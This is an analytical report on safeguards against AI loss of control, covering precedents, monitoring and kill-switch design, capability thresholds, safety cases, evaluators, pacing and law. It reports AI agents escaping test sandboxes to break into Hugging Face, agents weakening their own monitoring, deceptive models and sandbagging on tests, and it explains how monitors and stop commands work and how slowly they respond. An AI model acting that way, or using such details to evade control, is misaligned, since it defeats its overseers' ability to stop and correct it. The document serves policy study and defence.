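Critics of the principle often predict that it will lead governments to regulate many harmless things. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, examined how often this had happened. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a small number of publications.

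To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed:

- In 1976 the United States vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1971 American farmers planted extra corn because they expected a plant disease, southern corn leaf blight, to destroy much of the crop.
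- In 1977 American regulators wrongly treated the sweetener saccharin as a cause of cancer in people.
- US authorities were reluctant to allow food irradiation, which reduces harmful germs in food.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the science was still unsettled for roughly another third. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on, and cases where reducing one risk had increased another. The four false alarms mainly cost money, although the swine flu programme also led to some deaths.

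Hansen and Tickner's numbers cannot establish their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. The 88 cases are a collection of complaints, so four out of 88 is the share of complaints that passed a strict test, not the share of precautionary rules that were unnecessary. Some of the unsettled cases may yet prove to be false alarms. The agency had also chosen most of its other case studies because somebody had ignored a warning, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often warnings are ignored.

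The review is better evidence against the critics' examples. People who thought regulation excessive wrote much of the literature that supplied the list, and they had good reason to include their best cases. When the agency prepared an earlier volume in 2001, it asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none it considered suitable.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group sceptical of much environmental regulation, objected to the definition in an article published by Cambridge Network. It gave the example of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link to autism, some parents refused the vaccine and their children caught dangerous diseases. Hansen and Tickner list the MMR scare among the alarms that led to no regulation, so it does not count as a regulatory false alarm. Excluding it makes sense in a study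 of regulation, but leaves out some of the harm that false alarms do. An exaggerated AI scare could likewise lead a hospital to give up a useful tool without any change in the law.

The comparison with AI is weak in other ways. Saccharin stayed the same while scientists studied it, so they could eventually find out whether the alarm was false. Evidence that this year's AI models are safe may not apply to next year's. Each of the four confirmed cases also concerned one product, disease or technique, while a halt to AI training would affect a technology with thousands of uses. A mistaken halt could therefore do far more harm than the needless measures against saccharin did.

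### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and infect people, although nothing of the kind had happened. The pause was voluntary, and researchers seem to have kept to it.

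About 150 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the estimated danger of each type of experiment, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The safeguards included sealed laboratories and weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harm did not appear. By 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

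This pause would fit Steel's version well. It covered only a few kinds of experiment, and safeguards replaced it after about seven months, so it is unlikely to have delayed any medicine by much. It is also a good precedent for what Amodei now wants from a slowdown, which is time for the people who understand a technology to work on its dangers before anything terrible happens.

Other features of the case are harder to reproduce. The biologists were a fairly small community with little money at stake in 1974, and a public agency could later enforce the rules by withholding grants, whereas AI developers are competing companies with enormous investments. The biologists could also name the experiments that worried them, while a halt to all more capable models would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones. AI developers also have no equally dependable way to make a model that cannot function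 outside the laboratory.

Most of the fears behind the pause now look exaggerated, since scientists have used the technique for decades without the disasters that Berg's group had in mind. The pause could not count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition, because no regulator had imposed it. Even if it was a false alarm, some biologists lost only a few months of work. A halt that lasted until AI developers could prove they were in control might go on for many years, and nobody could say in advance how much would be lost.

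## Which safeguards can be built in advance, and at what cost

AI developers have no safeguard as dependable as the weakened bacteria that helped Paul Berg's group return to their experiments. Since the Hugging Face attack, though, the leading companies have adopted several weaker ones, and their published accounts give some idea of how these work and what they cost.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

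The cheapest safeguard is often to give an agent less access. An agent that pays invoices, for example, doesn't need access to the payroll. Holding its payments for a day gives the overseer time to cancel one.

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Each job runs in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and engineers have cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses before they are exploited.

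OpenAI gives no total cost, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many jobs using Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer systems. For an ordinary business, the main drawback is that safeguards make AI agents less useful. For example, an agent with no internet access can't look up whether a supplier has moved.

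Barriers also fail, and monitoring can catch the failure when they do. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a model in training reached the live internet through a mistake in the network's settings. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

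Developers can also make a model's release reversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first gave to a limited number of its own staff. When the staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

### Noticing trouble and stopping it

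A stop command lets the overseer act on what she learns from records and monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that use little computing and inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

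OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. If the alert concerns a serious breach and the people on call cannot tell within another 30 minutes whether it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. In June, before this rule, staff let a run continue after an alarm. The new rule will sometimes interrupt harmless research.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out the order, and Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job gets an identity number, and each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that number still has permission. After someone withdraws permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions to cope with the volume of requests.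 If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to the models, so an agent would gain nothing by crashing it.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives. With the alert and review included, a response that met all of OpenAI's targets could take about an hour from when the monitor first detected a problem. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took several hours to gain wide access, but too slow at Knight Capital, which needed an automatic limit.

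Ordinary programs may also keep running after a job is stopped, but without further help from the model. OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or said how often false alarms have stopped a job. Any organisation that relies on a stop command should practise using it before an emergency.

### A conditional commitment from start to finish

Overseers may have the power to stop a model but face pressure not to use it, especially just before a launch. A conditional commitment states that if a model can do X, protection Y must be in place. This strengthens the overseers' authority by settling part of the argument in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such commitments in company policies, including promises to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready.

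For example, a company could promise that if a model can break into at least 20% (an invented figure) of well-defended computer networks without human help, the company will train that model only in its most secure environment and monitor all its tool use.

To test a new model, the company builds 50 practice networks and tells the model to break into each one. A model with a true success rate of 20% would break into six or fewer about one time in ten. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing such a model below 5%, the company decides beforehand to clear a model only if it breaks into five or fewer. The new model breaks into six, so the protections apply even though its 12% success rate in the test is below the threshold.

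The margin for error also causes false alarms. Under the same rule, a model with a true success rate of only 10% would trigger the protections about 38% of the time. With 200 practice networks instead of 50, the company could cut that to about 1% and still keep the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model below 5%, but someone would have to build the extra 150 networks.

Extra tests won't help if all of them underestimate the model. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. If past experience suggests that better tools could double a model's success rate, the company should treat a measured 10% as 20%. It also needs to repeat the test as training continues, because further training may make earlier results out of date.

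Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In the example, the advisers would recommend the stricter protections because six exceeds the threshold of five. An outside evaluator should then examine the records of all 50 attempts, rerun some of the attempts, and confirm that the protections are running, so that the company is not the only judge of its own safeguards.

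OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, while a "Critical" one needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so it required the strictest security for work on Astra and monitored all use of the model with tools. That finding and the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause some training of its latest models for two weeks and to keep its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

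Testing also changed a release decision in September. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after it proved more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was a normal product decision because users would not have liked the model. It is encouraging that the tests mattered, but a company gives up less by withholding a poor product than a profitable one.

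Critics worry that rules written now will entrench poor methods, and OpenAI's framework supports this concern to some extent. The version with these thresholds dates from April 2025, and by August 2026 the company was rewriting it as outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A law that had copied it would now require outdated tests. Legislators could instead require companies to have thresholds and let an agency revise the details. The agency would have to explain its revisions publicly, though, because easy revision would also make it easy to raise a threshold just before a model crossed it.

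### Safety cases and false assurance

A conditional commitment triggers protections but does not establish that they are good enough. A safety case is meant to do that through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For example, a hospital might argue that its brain-scan tool will not delay urgent treatment. It would need test results for each type of bleed, a plan for when the tool fails, and evidence that staff can carry out the plan. The official who approves the tool gets better information and can ask a specialist about any step of the argument she cannot judge herself.

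OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use, an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching those industries' rigour will be hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The company says its new requirements slow model releases.

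A long document can make people feel safer than they are. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* recounts that in August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models while its safeguards held. The next month, it concluded that its models' break-ins had involved real misalignment after all. The report may still have been right that the models posed little immediate danger, but its readers had to rely on Anthropic's judgement of evidence it had gathered itself.

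In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write reporting rules that are hard for a determined company to game. He notes that Anthropic has one safety framework for California's law and another for its own policy. Companies can have good reasons for keeping two documents, but an auditor should check the one that governs what engineers do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

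Outside evaluators can supply information and expertise that a regulator lacks, and they are less likely than employees to want a launch to go ahead. In his September plan, Amodei proposed as a first step that every frontier company give a team of outsiders roughly the access an employee has, much as some banking supervisors already work inside banks. The evaluators would check that companies keep their safety promises, report incidents, and study how models develop during training. His second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and his third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

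Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how the four will divide the work. For example, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

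Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

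Even incomplete access to an AI company is useful to outside evaluators. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff to estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This would have been very hard to measure from the finished products alone.

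Giving evaluators this access takes up companies' staff time and raises the risk of leaking trade secrets. Evaluators are also scarce. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* complains of METR's "monopoly on trust", and if the same few people assess every company, they may miss the same faults everywhere.

The federal government has encouraged outside checks without requiring them. On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of protection: controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so a company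 can choose a less demanding auditor than its rivals do.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Self-regulation has failed under commercial pressure before. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Amodei himself says voluntary rules are not enough.

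### How much time a slower pace buys

Slower development gives overseers more time. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

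Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both views can be right, because Anthropic may lose customers during the delay, but its researchers can keep improving their methods and use them when training begins.

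The delay could still help if staff use the time well. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90, with an exception for safety work. The AI Futures Project estimated the effects of each measure.

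| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

The waiting periods have more effect because they apply again with every new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is not longer because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The forecasts are very uncertain, but none comes close to the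 extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge correctly how dangerous a model is, but it would hold back harmless research, and companies might get round it by using their computers more efficiently.

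Outsiders also need a way to check whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a document for investors, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. But a regulator couldn't rely on such a disclosure for every pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". An embedded evaluator could at least confirm when a training run starts.

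### Rivals, antitrust law and China

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperating. The companies could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law imposing the same waiting period on every frontier company would avoid much of this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves.

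An American law would not bind Chinese developers, however. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's development. Neither response suggests that an international agreement is close.

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. A six-week delay fits easily within that lead, but an extra year or two would use it up. His proposals include stricter controls on exports of AI chips, which might lengthen the lead, and talks with China. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing its lead. Competition with China is therefore a strong objection to a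 long slowdown by one country, but a much weaker one to short delays or better monitoring.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California already have rules that mention loss of control, and New York's will follow in January. Congress has not passed a comparable law.

| Law or proposal | Position in December 2026 | What it requires concerning loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with binding duties under the AI Act | Signatories must assess loss of control as a risk in its own right, decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable, and not proceed if a model exceeds it |
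| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a plan covering catastrophic risks, including models that get round oversight inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; applies from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same duties as SB 53, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Public safety plans and incident reports, with a federal power to order an emergency shutdown |
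| Casar–Sanders bill | Proposed in Congress | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI |

The EU's code is the most demanding of the rules already in operation, because it requires companies that sign it to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can refuse to sign, but it must then show the authorities that it meets the same legal duties in another way.

SB 53 lets companies decide how much risk to accept. It does cover their internal use of models, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes some internal uses where a model might circumvent oversight. But the law's duty to report a loss of control applies when it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, which helps explain why Tyler Johnston thought the American laws would not cover such events.

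The FRONTIER Act would apply much of the California and New York approach nationwide. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that it would permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules in this area, even if the responsible federal official chose not to act. The Act also would not require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any set level. Amodei wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants courts to be able to hold a company liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it followed the rules. Such liability would help with false assurance, since a company could not use a completed safety report as a defence.

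Supporters of an outright ban think such measures are too weak. Greg Casar, who proposed the ban with Bernie Sanders, argues that slowing down is no substitute for outlawing AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Their bill would not rely on companies' safety cases, but officials would still need a way to recognise a superintelligent system before anyone finished building it.

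Other critics expect regulation to help the companies it is supposed to restrain. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that firms with large legal teams will write the rules and shut out competitors. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop AI.

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. A small firm that builds products on someone else's model falls below both thresholds. But a company trying to catch up with OpenAI might struggle to pay for monitoring and evaluators while it is still losing money. Governments could reduce that disadvantage by sharing testing tools or paying for some assessments. They could also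 require officials to publish their reasons for blocking a model and let companies appeal in court.

### Which safeguards depend on the concern

Narrow permissions, reversible actions, records and a tested stop command would be worth having even if the worry about AI outrunning human oversight turns out to be mistaken, because they limit the damage from fraud and ordinary software faults. Knight Capital needed most of them in 2012, when faulty trading software lost it more than $400 million. Incident reports would also help, even if they only showed that serious failures were rare.

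If AI never exceeded human oversight, it would still be useful to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks and to commit to protecting those that can, because criminals might steal or misuse them. Outside audits would still help customers and investors check what companies say. Companies would have less reason to pay for monitoring that adds 20% to the cost of computing, or to have a team spend months looking for models that secretly resist their developers. Safety cases would still make sense for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but probably not for every research job.

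Slowing AI development is the safeguard whose value depends most on whether humans could really lose control of AI. A short delay can give engineers time to fix security problems whether or not that danger is real. A slowdown of many years would have far greater downsides, so its supporters need much better evidence of the danger.

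## The objection that the concern is speculative

People who oppose costly safeguards against losing control of AI often call the danger speculative. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University, has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. But after the Hugging Face attack, in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he called human extinction through AI "a made-up risk" that people have absorbed from science fiction. He could not rule it out, but he put it in the same class as aliens landing tomorrow.

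### Four things the word can mean

A danger may be speculative because nobody has seen it happen, it is improbable, nobody can give it a reliable probability, or no test could show whether it is real. People easily confuse these senses, and Kaplan's example of aliens suggests several at once, but an argument for one does not establish the others.

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Nobody had seen the asteroid hit anything, and an impact was improbable, but the estimate was well founded, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. A peace agreement between two countries at war may be quite likely even though nobody can reliably estimate its probability. The chance that an even number of people stood on London Bridge at noon on a given day in 1700 is about one half, though nobody will ever find out whether the number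 was even.

A severe loss of control is speculative in the sense that it has not happened. People have been able to shut down every AI system so far. The two sides disagree about whether it is improbable, though many people on both sides accept that nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. Nobody could learn from human extinction afterwards, but researchers can test many of the steps that might lead to it, such as whether agents break out of sealed environments and whether their supervisors notice.

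One version of the concern is almost untestable. If someone believes that a capable enough system would behave perfectly until it was sure of winning, then both good and bad behaviour support her belief. She should be able to name some other evidence that would change her mind, perhaps from examining the model's internals.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the word in another sense in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call a risk speculative if people do not know whether the true risk is zero and more research could tell them. By this definition, YR4 was a speculative risk and nuclear war is not. They think catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. Calling a risk speculative in this sense is nearly the opposite of calling it untestable, and it seems a good reason to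 do the research, as astronomers did when they kept watching YR4.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but considers this only a difference of degree. Forecasts of nuclear war are uncertain too. When forecasters on the website Metaculus estimated the chance of a nuclear war before 2050, the middle half of their answers ran from 16% to 40%. Facts known only to a few governments, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan soon, could change those answers a great deal.

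### Whether a policy needs a probability

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, describes three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. An insurer can point to a reference class, a set of similar past events such as accidents among drivers in the same city. An astronomer can point to a physical model. A forecaster who has neither has to ask others to trust their judgement.

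Critics argue that extinction through AI has no useful reference class, because past animal extinctions and industrial revolutions are no guide to whether anyone will build an AI system that people cannot control. Nobody has a reliable model of it either, so estimates rest on judgement, and they differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

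A good record on other questions would not show which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. But such events are so rare that showing she was the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

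Their argument also has the political premise that a government owes people reasons they could accept when it restricts their freedom, and that a guess is not such a reason, even when an expert makes it.

Paul Christiano, one of the people most worried about AI, agrees with much of this. He helped invent RLHF, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and gave three public lectures in November 2026. He thinks there is a high risk that within three years AI systems will take over, so that people can no longer stop them. But he also said that there is no model or reference class for estimating the risk, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. He felt that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip, and he hoped the real chance was much lower because people will take more care. The host who introduced the published lectures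 then urged people to help drive the risk "down from 50%". Narayanan and Kapoor had complained about exactly this kind of change, from a vague fear to a number that sounds like a measurement.

The lack of a defensible probability estimate does not favour either side, though, because if nobody can defend an estimate of 10%, nobody can defend one of 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader replied in the comments that this is also a confident claim about something nobody can estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That rule is reasonable for a democracy, but it does not reduce the danger from AI.

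The AI Futures Project compares the demand for firmer evidence with reactions to COVID-19 in early March 2020. Some people saw the virus spreading fast in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others replied that this assumed too much, because most alarms come to nothing. The AI Futures Project thinks people should have acted on their best guess. It acknowledges that it picked a case where the alarm was right, and mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a false alarm. The COVID-19 example shows that a lack of proof is a poor reason to assume safety, though one case cannot show how often best guesses about new dangers are correct.

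A government can work out how likely a danger would have to be for a safeguard to be worth its price, even without an estimate of how likely the danger is. If no warning would come in time, the hypothetical $3 million safeguard from the cost model pays for itself when the chance of the danger is above 0.6%. If the safeguard also saves $2 million by catching fraud and ordinary software faults, that threshold falls to 0.2%. If those savings reach $3 million, the safeguard pays for itself however unlikely the danger is.

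Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. Their commenter sensibly added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Records, monitoring and a working stop command plausibly meet both conditions. A halt of many years does not, because whether it is worthwhile depends on whether the true risk is closer to 0.38% or to 50%. The objection is therefore a strong one against such a halt.

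### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades, because businesses have to develop products, reorganise their work and satisfy safety rules before a new ability makes much difference. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing, but argue that what matters is how much power people give it.

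Some who consider the concern speculative think ordinary adoption will filter out dangerous systems. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it steals them, the owner will switch it off and have it redesigned, so a system like that would never end up running a factory. Once a system has an important job, people can control it without approving each action, by limiting its access, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a preset limit. On this view, AI systems that deceive their developers are an engineering problem, and AI itself will help catch them.

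The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. While hospitals were still hesitating over AI tools to predict sepsis, 76% of the doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The users who matter most to the risk of losing control are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company need not wait decades before using its own model.

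It also argues that ordinary controls will probably not always be enough. They work well for systems roughly as capable as people, and they provide more time to prepare. But a good password will keep out a petty criminal, not a determined foreign intelligence service, and an agency targeted by such a service also has to make sure its own staff are loyal. The comparison holds only if AI becomes both that capable and that hostile, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

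The incidents of July 2026 exposed a gap in their argument. Slow adoption did not protect anyone, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had adopted them. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

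They still think the incidents support their view in one important respect. The agents' bad behaviour became public, and drew a fierce reaction, while the agents were far from able to do serious harm and very bad at hiding what they had done. They think people learn to manage a normal technology in this way. Whether the companies will now change their behaviour is, for them, an open question and a test of their whole approach. The known incidents fit this account well, but they include only the ones that somebody caught.

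The two camps now agree more than they did about what to do next. Narayanan and Kapoor think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they do not think the problem of controlling AI agents is solved. They expect control to keep up with AI's abilities only if companies and governments invest in it, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

They still oppose rules that would keep powerful models out of most people's hands. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published two months before the attack, they argued that a government needs a stronger justification when it acts before any harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They would rather make society resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find the weak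 points in their own computers. Their argument about restricting people who are not responsible is strong against limiting releases to prevent misuse, because that would punish a toolmaker for what criminals do. It is much weaker against rules on how companies run their own agents, because the company that such rules would restrict was the one whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Contrived tests and loose talk of intention

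Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raised a different doubt in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They argued that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not share, was uncomfortably similar to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language.

The ape researchers hoped to find language and relied heavily on striking anecdotes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", which might have been a new phrase or just separate names for the water and the bird. After studying films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, the psychologist Herbert Terrace decided that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' cues. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in work on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theory, and a readiness to write that a model "wants" or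 "pretends". In some tests, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then reported its ruthlessness as a finding. Summerfield and colleagues concluded that the evidence for scheming was weaker than it looked, but not that scheming was impossible.

The 2026 incidents weaken the objection that the evidence is contrived, because real companies lost credentials and nobody had told the agents to leave their test environments. But most of the agents that broke into outside systems had hacking tasks and fewer safeguards than usual, so a critic can still argue that the conditions encouraged the behaviour.

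The evidence is also less anecdotal than it was. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators could count how many of several hundred agents had joined in, rather than rely on one memorable transcript. The companies have also run some of the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues found missing, with mixed results. OpenAI's models were much less likely to attack the company's systems when given ordinary ChatGPT instructions, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer signs that its surroundings were real.

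The criticism about intention is still valid. Anthropic changed its mind about whether its incidents showed misalignment, although the incidents had not changed, and OpenAI still cannot explain why two of its agents weakened their own monitoring.

For many purposes, an overseer does not need to know what an agent intended. If it steals a password, she has to notice and stop it either way. Intention matters more for predicting what the agent will do next, especially whether it would resist being switched off. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but he names two main steps that were missing: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. Those are very large steps. The attack is good evidence that agents can coordinate a break-in without permission, but much weaker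 evidence that they would go on to fight their developers for control.

### Whether it distracts from present harms

Some critics think talk of catastrophe does damage even if it turns out to be partly right. AI already produces biased decisions and spreads misinformation, and public attention is limited. If newspapers are full of stories about human extinction, readers may stop caring about a benefits office that wrongly rejects claims.

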